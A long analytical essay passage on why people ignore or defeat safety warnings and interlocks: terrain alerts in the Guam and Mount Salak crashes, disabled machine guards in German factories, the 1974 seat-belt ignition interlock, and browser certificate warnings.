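Researchers at the Volpe center, part of the US transport department, modelled 44 crashes of small turbine-powered aircraft that had no terrain warning. According to the NTSB, they concluded that the early system could have prevented 33 of the crashes and the improved one 42. They also studied nine airline and charter crashes in detail. In seven of these, the improved system would have given at least 20 seconds more warning than the early one, which they assumed would give 12 to 15 seconds.

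These estimates assume that the system is on and the crew responds. In four of the nine crashes, the early system was already on board and should have prevented the accident. In two of those it was disconnected or broken, and in the other two the crew did not act decisively on the warning. The researchers still credited the early system with much of the fall in such crashes since 1975. A separate warning for air traffic controllers, which the FAA introduced in 1977, may also have contributed.

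### Guam, 1997: a warning inhibited for two and a half years

The controllers' version is called the minimum safe altitude warning. Software in the radar system compares the altitude each aircraft reports with the safe altitude for its position, and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low or soon will be. The controller then has to warn the pilot by radio.

Guam's main approach radar got this software in 1990, covering everything within 55 nautical miles. It produced so many nuisance alerts that in 1993 staff prepared a new version that ignored aircraft within 54 miles. That left coverage only in a ring one mile wide, well out to sea, which was less than 4% of the original area.

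The investigators found that the problem was deliberate, although FlightGlobal had first reported it as a software error. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) says that staff at the Guam facility, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly agreed on the change as a temporary measure until they found a better solution. Nobody documented the agreement, and the FAA could not later explain the specific reasons for it. FAA rules allowed temporary inhibition of the warnings but called for a brief written report each time.

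The FAA had several opportunities to notice the problem:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1994 | The FAA's technical centre delivers the new software to Guam. The same month, the NTSB accepts FAA guidance on keeping inhibited areas small, which it had requested after an airliner hit power cables inside one. |
| February 1995 | The inhibition takes effect. |
| July 1995 | FAA evaluators note it as "informational", so nobody has to correct it. The FAA also reviews Guam in a nationwide check of altitude-warning settings. |
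| April 1996 | Guam installs another version of the software, with the same inhibition. |
| April 1997 | A second FAA evaluation does not mention it. |
| 18 July 1997 | Guam staff receive a briefing on how to respond to altitude warnings. |

Early on 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three nautical miles from Guam's airport. FAA's *Boeing 747-300* records that 228 of the 254 people on board died. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The captain, who was tired and confused about whether the beam was working, descended too early, and the other two crew members did not challenge him in time.

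In a simulation without the inhibition, the radar system gave a visual and audible alert 64 seconds before the crash. The approach controller would have had to pass the warning to the airport tower, which had no working radar display, and the tower controller would have had to radio the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for the controllers to relay the warning and for the crew to avoid the hill. It also found from the flight data that a climb begun 12 seconds before impact would probably have cleared the terrain by about 450 feet. That would have left the two controllers about 50 seconds to pass on the message.

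It is less certain that they would have done so. The approach controller was talking to another control centre when the alert would have sounded, and that call lasted eight more seconds. He had stopped monitoring the flight, although he was still responsible for it. A separate radar display showed a silent warning six seconds before the crash, but he did not notice it. An audible alert would have been harder to miss, but he might have learned to ignore it if the system had been giving false alarms all along.

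The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, after adjusting its settings to reduce false alerts. Controllers still got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. Almost all of these were probably needless, whereas at most 58% of alerts were needless at the centres where Wickens and colleagues found that controllers kept responding. But a controller can check an aircraft's altitude in a few seconds, so keeping the warning seems well worth 18 such checks a day.

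The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the crew's errors and listed the inhibition of the warning system as a contributing factor. The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) includes the NTSB's conclusion that the FAA's quality assurance for the system was inadequate.

The crew had also received warnings in the cockpit. Nine seconds before impact, the early ground-proximity system gave a "sink rate" alert, and the first officer replied "sink rate okay". Three seconds later, he called for the captain to abandon the landing. In another simulation, the improved system gave a "pull up" warning 45 seconds before impact, but it was not yet certified for that model of 747.

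### Mount Salak, 2012: switched off after ten seconds

A Sukhoi Superjet crashed near Jakarta on 9 May 2012 while its Russian manufacturer was demonstrating the new airliner to potential customers. All 45 people on board died. The aircraft had a terrain map. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012), by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (NTSC), reconstructs the flight from the cockpit recordings and flight data.

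The crew had permission to descend to 6,000 feet and fly a circle, although the published minimum safe altitude there was 6,900 feet. The captain had to keep selecting new headings for the aircraft to circle, but he stopped while he and a guest in the cockpit talked about the terrain display and fuel consumption. Shortly after that conversation, the aircraft reached the last heading he had selected, stopped turning and flew south towards Mount Salak. The pilots apparently did not notice.

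| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 162 | The captain shows the guest the terrain display while facing away from the mountain and says there is "no problem with terrain, at this moment". The guest agrees that it is flat. |
| 93 | The aircraft stops turning and flies south. |
| 42 | The captain starts a right turn. |
| 38 | Warning: "Terrain ahead, pull up". |
| 36 to 30 | Warning: "Avoid terrain", six times. The co-pilot asks, "What is that?" |
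| 28 | The captain switches off the terrain warning and suggests that the database may be at fault. |
| 14 | Last chance to avoid the mountain, according to simulator tests. |
| 7 | A different system warns that the wheels are not down. The captain briefly raises the nose, which disconnects the autopilot. |

The simulator tests, flown by test pilots with the same terrain data, showed that the system was working properly and that the crew could have avoided the mountain by responding correctly within 24 seconds of the first warning. The captain switched the system off ten seconds after that warning, so he still had 14 seconds to change his mind.

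As the manufacturer's lead test pilot, he had supervised and taken part in nine flights to certify this terrain warning system. But his chart showed little terrain, cloud probably hid the mountain, and the display had just shown nothing ahead, so he had good reason to think the land was flat. Because the warning contradicted this, he looked for a fault in it.

The system was designed to avoid needless warnings, which may have made this one more surprising. In straight flight, it searched only a narrow strip ahead, widening by 1.5 degrees on each side, so that mountains beside the route would not set it off. When the aircraft began to turn, the system searched the area the turn would cover. In the simulator, the dangerous terrain appeared to the right of the aircraft's path, so the captain's turn probably brought the mountain into the search area. That would explain why the warning came four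 seconds later.

Switching off the terrain map left the basic ground-proximity functions running, but they were little help against this mountain. They rely on a radio altimeter, which cannot detect a sheer cliff in time, and the aircraft hit a nearly vertical slope of about 85 degrees.

Suppose the captain was 95% sure that the warning was false. Climbing would probably have been unnecessary and somewhat embarrassing in front of a customer, but ignoring the warning would have carried a 5% chance of killing 45 people. He could have made the same guess about the database and still climbed.

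Jakarta's radar system could also warn controllers about low aircraft, but nobody had entered terrain data for the area around Mount Salak, and the audible alarm was off. The controller was handling 14 aircraft without the usual assistant or supervisor. He did not notice that the Superjet had disappeared until about 24 minutes after the crash.

In both accidents, an organisation had disabled or neglected a warning on the ground, and a crew member had dismissed one in the air. The FAA had years to find better settings for Guam, and its decision affected every flight that landed there, while the Superjet captain had seconds to make a decision that affected one flight. The two failures in the Superjet accident also needed separate remedies, such as an audit of Jakarta's radar and training for the captain to climb rather than press the button.

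### Finding the warnings that are off

After the Guam crash, the FAA rechecked altitude warnings at all 193 sites that had them. It found that one, in Fayetteville, North Carolina, still had settings that did not match its new radar. It also flew aircraft at 23 sites to see whether the warnings worked. According to the NTSB, the test at Florence, South Carolina, revealed a previously unknown area where warnings were inhibited. A flight test can find such gaps even when the records are wrong or missing.

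The FAA also surveyed staff at ten facilities. Controllers gave different answers about who could change the warning's settings, and most remembered only a brief overview of the system from their initial training. At three facilities, technicians had entered heights above the ground where the software required heights above sea level. At two of the three, this made the warning altitudes hundreds of feet too low.

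A computer can also generate a warning that never reaches the person it is for. In 1996, a small plane crashed near Brandywine, Maryland, killing three people, after the radar system had generated four low-altitude alerts. None of the controllers recalled seeing or hearing them. The NTSB found the room's only speaker for these alerts covered with heavy paper and what looked like masking tape. The FAA then required supervisors to check the speakers at the start of every shift. This check would not have revealed the problem on Guam, where the system generated no alerts.

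The FAA put software changes under central control and added altitude warnings to its regular evaluations of each facility. It also began requiring flight tests of the warnings when a new radar entered service and periodically afterwards. Its planned replacement for the radar software would record every inhibition and let a controller silence an alert while leaving it on the screen. These measures make it harder for a temporary inhibition to become permanent by accident, though putting an expiry date on each inhibition would be simpler.

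In September 1999, the FAA incorrectly told the NTSB that Guam's tower was receiving audible alerts. The tower had the equipment, but the approach facility never transferred the aircraft's data in the way needed to trigger the sound. The FAA fixed this the following month, more than two years after the crash.

Some sites had too many false alerts for a quick repair. The FAA left the warning at Aspen, in the Colorado mountains, out of service and told pilots about it. Such a notice doesn't replace the warning, but at least pilots know not to count on it. The FAA also asked managers at every site to report problem areas, and gave Aspen and Palm Springs help in reducing their false alerts.

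### When to obey first

Korean Air's 747 manual told crews to begin the recovery manoeuvre immediately when they heard "pull up", unless it was daylight, the weather was clear and they could see that there was no hazard. For milder alerts such as "sink rate", when they had more time, they were to correct whatever had caused the alert.

The Superjet's manual was less clear. It required pilots to act immediately on a red warning, but also allowed them to inhibit the terrain map if they doubted an alert, and then contact the manufacturer for an analysis. It did not state plainly that they should climb to safety first. A pilot who already suspected a fault could take this as permission to do what the captain did.

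A written rule is also of limited use without practice. Korean Air's training had covered ground-proximity alerts in the classroom but had not included simulator practice in avoiding terrain. After the Guam crash, the airline planned to add escape manoeuvres to its simulator training. Sukhoi retrained all its test pilots to respond properly to terrain warnings. The investigations of both accidents suggest that a prompt climb would probably have prevented the crashes, but they do not show how much training increases the chance that a surprised crew will climb.

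Training crews to obey terrain warnings cannot help if they never receive them. In a later accident, in 2015, a Trigana Air airliner flew into a mountain in the Indonesian province of Papua, killing all 54 people on board. FlightGlobal reports that investigators named the absence of terrain warnings as a direct contributing factor.

It makes sense for pilots to obey a terrain warning before checking it, even if most warnings are false, because an unnecessary climb usually does little harm and ignoring a real warning can kill everyone on board. But the number of false warnings matters as well as the percentage. A pilot who gets one false "pull up" in five years makes only one needless climb by following this rule. If Guam's controllers had ordered a climb for each of their 18 nuisance alarms a day, they would have disrupted more than 6,500 flights a year and sent many of them back into traffic.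 It was better for them to check the altitude first, and warn the pilot if it was wrong or if they could not tell.

The rule is also harder to justify when obeying it can cause harm. Needless hard braking by a car like Uber's in Tempe can cause a collision, and the nearly hard stop in Philadelphia left four patients without drugs they needed. Someone who has time to check an unreliable alert should generally do so before acting on it.

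Even if people obey warnings first, somebody has to investigate the false ones afterwards. A pilot who climbs to avoid a mountain that exists only in the terrain database has done the right thing, but the error will remain for the next crew unless the pilot reports it and the manufacturer corrects it.

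## Interlocks on factory machines and in 1974 cars

A machine with an interlock will not run until its user has met a safety condition, whereas a pilot who doubts a terrain warning can fly on. Milling machine operators usually have to close a door between themselves and the cutter. In most American cars of the 1974 model year, people in the front seats had to buckle their seat belts.

Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the current edition of ISO 14119, the dangerous parts of a machine with an interlocked guard must not operate until the guard is closed, and opening it while they are moving must trigger a stop command. In a common design, closing the guard door pushes a shaped metal tongue on the door, called an actuator, into a switch on the machine's frame. If a person could reach the moving parts before they stop, a lock must also hold the door shut until they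 have stopped (Görnemann, 2016, *Design and selection of interlocking devices in accordance with EN ISO 14119*).

The switch detects only the tongue, so a worker can unscrew the tongue from the door, or buy a spare, and leave it in the switch to run the machine with the door open. Makers of these switches admitted privately to German researchers that they sold far more tongues than switches.

### Why workers defeat machine guards

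Germany's statutory accident insurers had noticed serious accidents on machines with disabled guards. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study done for them, began with a survey of 940 people connected with metalworking companies, about 65% of them insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists. Nobody counted the protective devices, but on average the respondents estimated that workers had defeated 37% of them, either permanently or for certain tasks. The company specialists estimated just under a third.

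Inspectors then completed a longer questionnaire about 202 machines with a defeated device that they had found or staff had pointed out. This sample can't show how common the practice is, but it has much better information on the reasons. About a quarter of the operators said defeating the device made the work faster or more productive, and a similar share said it let them see the work. For 9%, the job was impossible otherwise.

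False alarms explain hardly any of this, because the door is nearly always open when its switch stops a machine. The burden of complying is a better explanation.

The guard on one machining centre, built in 2001, made the operator's job impossible. To finish large moulds, he had to steer the cutter by eye to a starting point inside a recess, which he could not see well enough through the window. The machine had a set-up mode for running with the door open, but it limited the cutter to 50 revolutions per minute, and the cutter needed at least 5,000 to survive contact with the metal. A spare tongue was therefore left permanently in the door switch, so that the machine could run at working speed with the door open.

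Many other machines had no safe mode for such work. Of 100 machines with devices defeated during automatic operation, 60 lacked a safe way to carry out the necessary manual tasks. So did 63 of the 82 with devices defeated in other modes. An overview in the same study gives the share as only 30% to 40%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even the lower estimate means that many workers could not have done their jobs with the guard working.

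The remaining 40 of the 100 machines had a safe mode, but workers defeated the guard anyway, which suggests that not just any safe mode is enough. On the lathes and milling machines in that group, the usual complaint was that the guard slowed the work.

Defeating a guard took 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of cases required no special tool or purchase. Workers could usually undo the change just as quickly, but in 69% of cases they did not restore the guard for automatic operation. A guard that someone defeats for a short adjustment may therefore stay disabled long after the adjustment is finished.

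The company tolerated the practice in nearly 60% of the cases, and in 14% the company or the operator's colleagues expected it. Staff from the machine's manufacturer had shown the customer how to do it in 19 cases, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a code or key. Apfeld and colleagues point out that defeating a guard hides the fault that led the operator to do so. Once the operator can clear jams quickly, nobody complains to the purchasing department, and the manufacturer goes on selling the same design.

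The operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. This looks like overconfidence, although the experts might also have exaggerated a danger that it is their job to prevent. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, but these figures don't show which group was right, because defeated devices did not cause all of the incidents and the study had no comparison group of intact machines.

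The survey's respondents attributed almost a quarter of accidents to defeated devices. If they were right about that and about the 37%, a rough calculation suggests that a machine with a defeated device has nearly twice as many accidents as an intact one. Defeating guards could therefore injure many people across a country even though an individual operator can do it for years without getting hurt.

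### Has the problem shrunk?

DGUV, the umbrella organisation of the German accident insurers, surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. The respondents estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 27% of machines, permanently on 10% and only for certain tasks on 17%, according to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. More than half thought the practice had become less common over the previous decade.

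The two surveys provide little evidence that metalworkers defeat fewer guards than they used to. The older figure of 37% is for devices in metalworking, while the newer figure of 27% is for machines in all industries. In wood and metal companies, the newer estimate is 40%. DGUV also recruited people through trade fairs, seminars and social media, which may have attracted those who already considered this a problem.

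The reasons seem to have changed little. Asked when workers most often defeat safeguards, 63% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52% named set-up and adjustment, and 51% named repairs. Half knew of a superior who was aware of a defeated safeguard, and 26% knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard. EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, summarised the survey in *Germany* (2022), which gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year.

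Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines in companies where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 23% elsewhere. DGUV sees this as evidence of managers' influence. Some managers probably encourage the practice by ignoring it, but others may tolerate it because they have bought machines that can't meet production targets with the guards working. A ban would help in the first kind of company, but the second would also need better machines or lower targets.

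### How ISO 14119 assesses the incentive

Designers once tried to stop people from defeating interlocks mainly by making the switches tamper-proof. *Safety of machinery* (2007), ISO's amendment to ISO 14119, cited research that traced the problem primarily to shortcomings in machine design. The 2013 edition of the standard added a method, developed by DGUV's research institute, for assessing the incentive to defeat a guard. ISO standards are voluntary, but European law separately requires manufacturers to build guards that people cannot easily bypass.

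The designer first takes basic precautions, such as fastening the switch securely, and then looks for reasons someone might defeat the interlock. According to Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, if there is a foreseeable motive, the designer tries to eliminate or minimise it by changing the machine or adding a special operating mode. The standard requires additional measures to make defeat harder only if a motive remains.

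The assessment is a table in which the designer lists every task and the operating modes in which someone could do it, then rates the benefit of working without the guard. *Stop manipulation*, a poster from the safety-equipment maker Pilz, uses 0 for no benefit, + for a minor benefit and ++ for a substantial one.

In a hypothetical machine that makes plastic bags, rollers pull film from a reel, and hot jaws behind an interlocked door seal and cut it. The machine has only an automatic mode, and opening the door stops everything.

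| Task | What the operator gains by defeating the interlock | Benefit | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal production | nothing | 0 | none |
| Threading a new reel | the rollers can feed the film while the operator guides it; otherwise the operator must pull it through by hand | ++ | a set-up mode with slow rollers and the jaws off |
| Lining up the print with the cut | a clear view of the jaws, which the window does not give | ++ | a larger window, a lamp and adjustment knobs outside the door |
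| Clearing a jam | no 45-second restart after each jam | ++ | a better film guide and a quick restart |
| Checking a finished bag | no need to stop the machine | + | a chute that delivers samples outside the guard |
| Cleaning | nothing, because the power is off | 0 | none |

A designer who considered only normal production would find no reason to defeat this guard, because the incentive comes from tasks that take up a small part of the day. Users who tried the similar checklist described in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* also commented that incentives could vary enormously between activities.

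Suppose the film jams 20 times a shift and the operator loses 15 minutes to restarts, about 3% of an eight-hour day. Apfeld and colleagues found that defeating a guard takes 12 minutes in an average case, so the operator would recover that time during the first shift. If a better film guide cuts the jams to four and the machine restarts in ten seconds, the operator loses only 40 seconds a shift, and defeating the guard is hardly worth the trouble.

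For threading, the operator turns a selector to set-up mode and opens the door. The rollers turn slowly, and only while the operator holds down a button on a hand-held control. The jaws stay open and cold. The designer should then rate the task again, ideally with an operator present, because a set-up mode can be too restrictive to be useful, like the one on the machining centre with the 50-revolution limit.

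### Why removing the incentive comes first

The designer of the bag machine could instead weld the tongue to the door and hide the switch. Operators would still have to thread the film and would still lose 15 minutes a shift to jams. Apfeld and colleagues expect that as long as people have to get around a guard to run a machine, such measures will only change how they do it. An operator who can't use a spare tongue might rewire the switch, which is harder for a supervisor to spot and for the next worker to undo.

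Even when welding protects the operator, it makes the work slower and more awkward. The set-up mode protects the operator and saves time. It also protects people during normal production, because an operator who never needs to defeat the guard for threading can't forget to restore it afterwards.

Some machining centres have a "process observation" mode, which allows work with very limited protection so that the operator can watch the process closely. Apfeld and colleagues report that operators often misuse it. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for designers, therefore says that designers must make it difficult or impossible to misuse an additional mode in regular operation. On the bag machine, the slow rollers and cold jaws would prevent such misuse, since nobody could make bags in set-up mode.

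Making an interlock harder to defeat still helps if operators have any incentive left to defeat it. Designers can use one-way screws, or coded tongues that fit only one switch. The machine's controls can also check whether the door signal ever changes. If the operator has loaded 30 reels and the door has apparently never opened, somebody has probably left a tongue in the switch, and the controls can keep the machine from running.

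No trial seems to compare these approaches on similar machines. The DGUV survey offers indirect support. In it, 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, while 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in but don't block the view. Light barriers may also be harder to defeat, so the difference doesn't show how much the lower burden contributed. They also can't replace every door, because they don't stop flying metal.

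Factories can add a missing set-up mode to older machines. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) advises companies that find a defeated guard to restore it at once and then ask the people involved, without assigning blame, why they defeated it. If the reason was a missing set-up mode, retrofitting one usually doesn't count as a substantial modification, the kind of change that could make the company legally responsible as the machine's manufacturer.

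### The cars that would not start

In the early 1970s, most Americans did not wear seat belts, and a warning light and buzzer had done little to change that. Some drivers silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them. For 1974 models, NHTSA let carmakers choose between automatic protection, such as airbags, and belts with an ignition interlock. Nearly all chose the interlock.

Sensors in the front seats detected weight. The car would start only if the driver, and anyone in the front passenger seat next to the door, buckled up after sitting down, so leaving a belt permanently fastened no longer worked as a way around the system. But the sensors could not distinguish a passenger from a heavy bag of groceries or a dog. Even a driver who always wore a belt could therefore be unable to start the car until they buckled in the groceries or moved them to the floor.

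The interlock raised belt use. IIHS observers found that roughly 60% of drivers in the interlocked cars wore belts, about twice the share in 1973 models with only a light and buzzer. Many of the unbelted drivers in interlocked cars had disconnected the wiring or paid a mechanic to do so, and some unbuckled once the engine was running.

Many owners also complained to Congress. In October 1974, little more than a year after the first of these cars went on sale, President Ford signed a law that prohibited NHTSA from requiring either the interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key.

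Drivers could not switch off the 1974 seat-belt interlock, so those who found it unreasonable demanded that it be abolished for everyone. A European driver who dislikes lane-keeping can switch it off for one journey, and German factory workers had managers who ignored it when they bypassed interlocks. The seat-belt interlock also bothered people who had no objection to seat belts, so it lost supporters it needed. Something similar happened on a small scale in the Philadelphia drug trial, where problems with four patients' treatment ended the hard stop for everyone.

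One repeal does not prove that every strict safeguard will be repealed. American rules for new cars already forbid an ordinary off switch for emergency braking, but that system rarely interrupts a careful driver, whereas the interlock checked every driver on every trip. Regulators should probably leave out the off switch only for safeguards that seldom act and are nearly always right when they do.

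### Reminders that go on longer

Congress had also limited the buzzer, a milder alternative to the interlock. The limit applied only to what NHTSA could require, so carmakers were free to do more, but for decades few did. Belt use rose mainly after 1984, when states began requiring people to wear seat belts.

Ford introduced a more persistent reminder in its 2000 models. It chimed on and off for about five minutes if the driver stayed unbuckled. IIHS observed that 76% of drivers wore belts in Fords with the reminder, compared with 71% in Fords without it. A later IIHS study of several makers found that drivers of cars with such reminders had a death rate about 6% lower. These effects are much smaller than the interlock's, but far more drivers already wore belts by then, and owners did not get the reminders banned.

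In 2012, Congress lifted the eight-second limit. It still prohibited NHTSA from requiring an interlock, but carmakers could now choose to use one to meet a standard. IIHS then tested longer reminders on drivers who admitted they did not always buckle up, and found that the reminders raised their belt use by as much as 34%. If that is a relative increase, someone who wore a belt on half of all trips would wear it on about two-thirds.

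IIHS has rated seat belt reminders since 2022. According to Motor1's *This Startling Statistic Is Why Seatbelt Reminders Have Gotten So Annoying*, the ratings consider volume, frequency and duration, and a car needs an audible reminder lasting 90 seconds to earn the top rating of "Good". A driver can stop the noise in a second by buckling up, so a louder and longer alert adds no burden for people who comply. With a lane-keeping system, the only comparable way to stop a needless beep for the rest of the trip is to switch the system off.

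The people who still don't wear belts may be the hardest to persuade. Motor1 reports that more than 90% of Americans use belts, yet 48% of the 22,713 people killed in cars in 2024 were unbelted. If 9% of people travel unbelted, they are about nine times as likely to die as everyone else. Belts only roughly halve the risk of death in a crash, so unbelted people must also have more crashes or worse ones, perhaps because they are more likely to speed or drink. Some of them will not buckle up after 90 seconds of reminders. Online shops sell a metal tongue that fits into the buckle and silences the reminder, just as a spare actuator fits into the door switch of a milling machine and defeats the interlock.

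## Security warnings in browsers and Windows

People who get a security warning on a computer often can't tell what the danger is, or whether there is one, whereas a driver who silences a seat-belt reminder knows what the belt is for. Browser makers and Microsoft have recorded how people respond to these warnings, and Google alone has recorded many millions of responses. Most of the data come from 2008 to 2017, and the warnings have changed since then.

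### Questions most users cannot answer

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website sends a certificate, a digital document used to prove the site's identity. The browser checks that a trusted authority has signed the certificate, that it names the right site and that it has not expired. If a check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning. The check may have failed because somebody on the network is impersonating the site to read or alter the user's data, but also because the site's owner forgot to renew the certificate or the clock on the user's computer is wrong.

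The browser usually can't distinguish an attack from a mistake, so it leaves the decision to the user. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes what a well-informed user would consider: how far to trust the local network, how sensitive the data on the site are, and whether the site normally works properly. A warning on a bank's site is therefore more worrying than one on a small club's page, because banks rarely make mistakes with certificates. But in earlier interviews that the paper cites, six people without technical expertise thought they could ignore warnings on a bank's site because banks have good security.

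Microsoft's User Account Control, introduced with Windows Vista in 2007, has a similar problem. Before a program makes a change that affects the whole system, such as installing software, Windows dims the screen and prompts the user to approve it. Often the user has just requested that change. The prompt names the program, but someone installing a free game can't tell from its name whether it contains malicious software. *User Account Control* (Fathi, 2008), a Microsoft vice president's account of the feature, reports a lab study in which only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one.

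### What people did with 25 million browser warnings

Many security specialists believed that people ignore all security warnings. The computer scientists Felten and McGraw wrote that users would always choose dancing pigs over security. Laboratory studies seemed to support this view. In one, between 55% and 100% of participants clicked through certificate warnings, depending on the browser and the site.

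Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured what people did on their own computers. The data came from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share it, and covered 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. Besides certificate warnings, they counted warnings about sites that spread malicious software and about phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords. Both browsers based the malware and phishing warnings on a list that Google maintains, and nearly all of these warnings were correct.

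| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings in five of the six groups, so the claim that they ignore all warnings is false. Earlier laboratory studies probably overstated how often people ignore them. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

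People may be responding to the warnings' precision, since they mostly obeyed the two types that were nearly always correct. But precision doesn't explain why people clicked through certificate warnings twice as often in Chrome as in Firefox, when both browsers make much the same checks.

Part of that gap comes from the way the browsers worked. Chrome did not let users past certificate warnings on some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, so its statistics left out warnings that people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this accounts for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to proceed, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Someone who turned back from one site but proceeded to a second site on nine visits would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The Firefox figure is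 also less reliable, because it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings in a pre-release version.

The warning's appearance also mattered. When Google briefly showed Chrome users a version of the Firefox warning, the share who turned back rose to 44%. The number of clicks needed to proceed seemed less important. More people got past Chrome's warning about malicious software, which took two clicks, than Firefox's, which took one.

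Linux users clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. Linux gives no extra protection against phishing, so the difference may reflect overconfidence among technically skilled users. Some may just have been curious, and a phishing page does no harm until the visitor falls for it.

People also clicked through the most common type of certificate error faster and more often than other types. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. However, someone who opens the same office page every morning and knows it lacks a proper certificate would also click through quickly, and would usually be right to do so.

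### How quickly attention fades

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that is repeated. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used brain scans and found that activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply when people saw a security warning for only the second time.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 15 people through a working week. Each day, the participants lay in a scanner and rated the severity of 40 warnings, shown four times each, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest changed each time, for example by turning red or jiggling.

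On the first day, participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in each warning. By the fifth day, the average had fallen to about 7.4. Participants regained overnight about half of the attention they had lost during the day, by a rough calculation from the study's estimates. The brain scans showed no significant recovery by the fifth day. People lost attention more slowly when the warnings changed, but they recovered no more overnight than with fixed warnings.

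The researchers then tested whether habituation affects what people do. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded three apps each weekday to their own phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students to reject any app whose list included one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card.

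At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing designs rejected 76%. Varying the design therefore prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

This decline happened even though more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, a much higher precision than most hospital alarms have. But the apps were harmless, so students may have learned that ignoring a warning had no consequences. That can't explain why the fixed warnings did worse, since the apps were harmless in both groups. Habituation is the more likely reason.

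The students saw nearly five warnings a day, whereas most Chrome users saw one certificate warning a month or fewer, according to Felt and colleagues. Habituation is probably a bigger problem for warnings that appear every day. It is also unclear whether varying a warning's design would keep working for years, and people might find it harder to recognise a fake warning if the real one kept changing.

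### A redesign that changed behaviour more than understanding

Chrome's old certificate warning gave the safe and unsafe choices equal prominence. Felt and colleagues made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to the site behind the word "Advanced". They also replaced the technical explanation with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. In the summer of 2014, they showed four versions to users of pre-release Chrome:

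| Version | Turned back |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design, grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new design, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone made almost no difference. After Google released the grey version to all users, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Novelty therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though few users had seen the warning often enough to get used to it.

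Understanding improved much less. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked getting malicious software or having a hacker read the email. With the new text, 49% chose the email, compared with 38% for the old text, but guessing would have given 50%. The researchers also asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's site. With each text, only 18% chose bank statements. Most people thought everything listed was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

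So the design persuaded people to take the recommended action without teaching them why. This helps during an attack, but Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings signaled real attacks. If one in 100 did, and people responded to real and false warnings alike, then for every 10,000 warnings the redesign would protect 25 more people from an attack and turn about 2,475 more away from a safe site. That may be a good trade if the people turned away only wanted to read an article, but a worse one if they had to file a tax return.

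Akhawe and Felt mention the argument that even false warnings should discourage people from visiting a site, because losing visitors gives its owner a reason to install a valid certificate. The argument holds only if the owner is at fault.

### Removing the causes of false warnings

*Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) analysed 361 million error reports from Chrome and other browsers built on its code, covering the year to March 2017. It found that more than half of certificate errors came from the user's device or network, rather than from a mistake by the website's owner. Some computers had the wrong date, for example, and some office firewalls intercepted secure traffic to inspect it. Someone whose clock is wrong may get warnings on one site after another, and turning back from each won't help.

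Google made four changes to Chrome, including warnings that were more specific about how to fix the problem. Acer and colleagues expected these changes to replace about 25% of certificate warnings. That would spare people many needless interruptions but hardly change the share of warnings that were real. If one warning in 100 had been real, removing 25 false ones would raise the share to one in 75.

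Site owners also had problems to fix. Governments ran 65% of the most-visited sites with certificate warnings, so people were learning to click through warnings on sites where they might pay taxes. Free certificates that renew automatically, which became widely available around 2016, should have reduced these problems. Their effect on the total number of warnings is harder to judge, because more sites were starting to offer secure connections, and only sites that offer them can cause certificate warnings.

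Browser makers could also avoid repeating a warning that the user had already judged to be false. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) describes a field experiment that compared six rules for how long a browser should remember this decision. Repeating the warning at every visit undermines trust in the browser, but remembering the decision forever could make a single mistake permanent. Chrome chose to remember it for a week. Hospitals face the same choice with repeated drug alerts.

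### Fewer prompts in Windows

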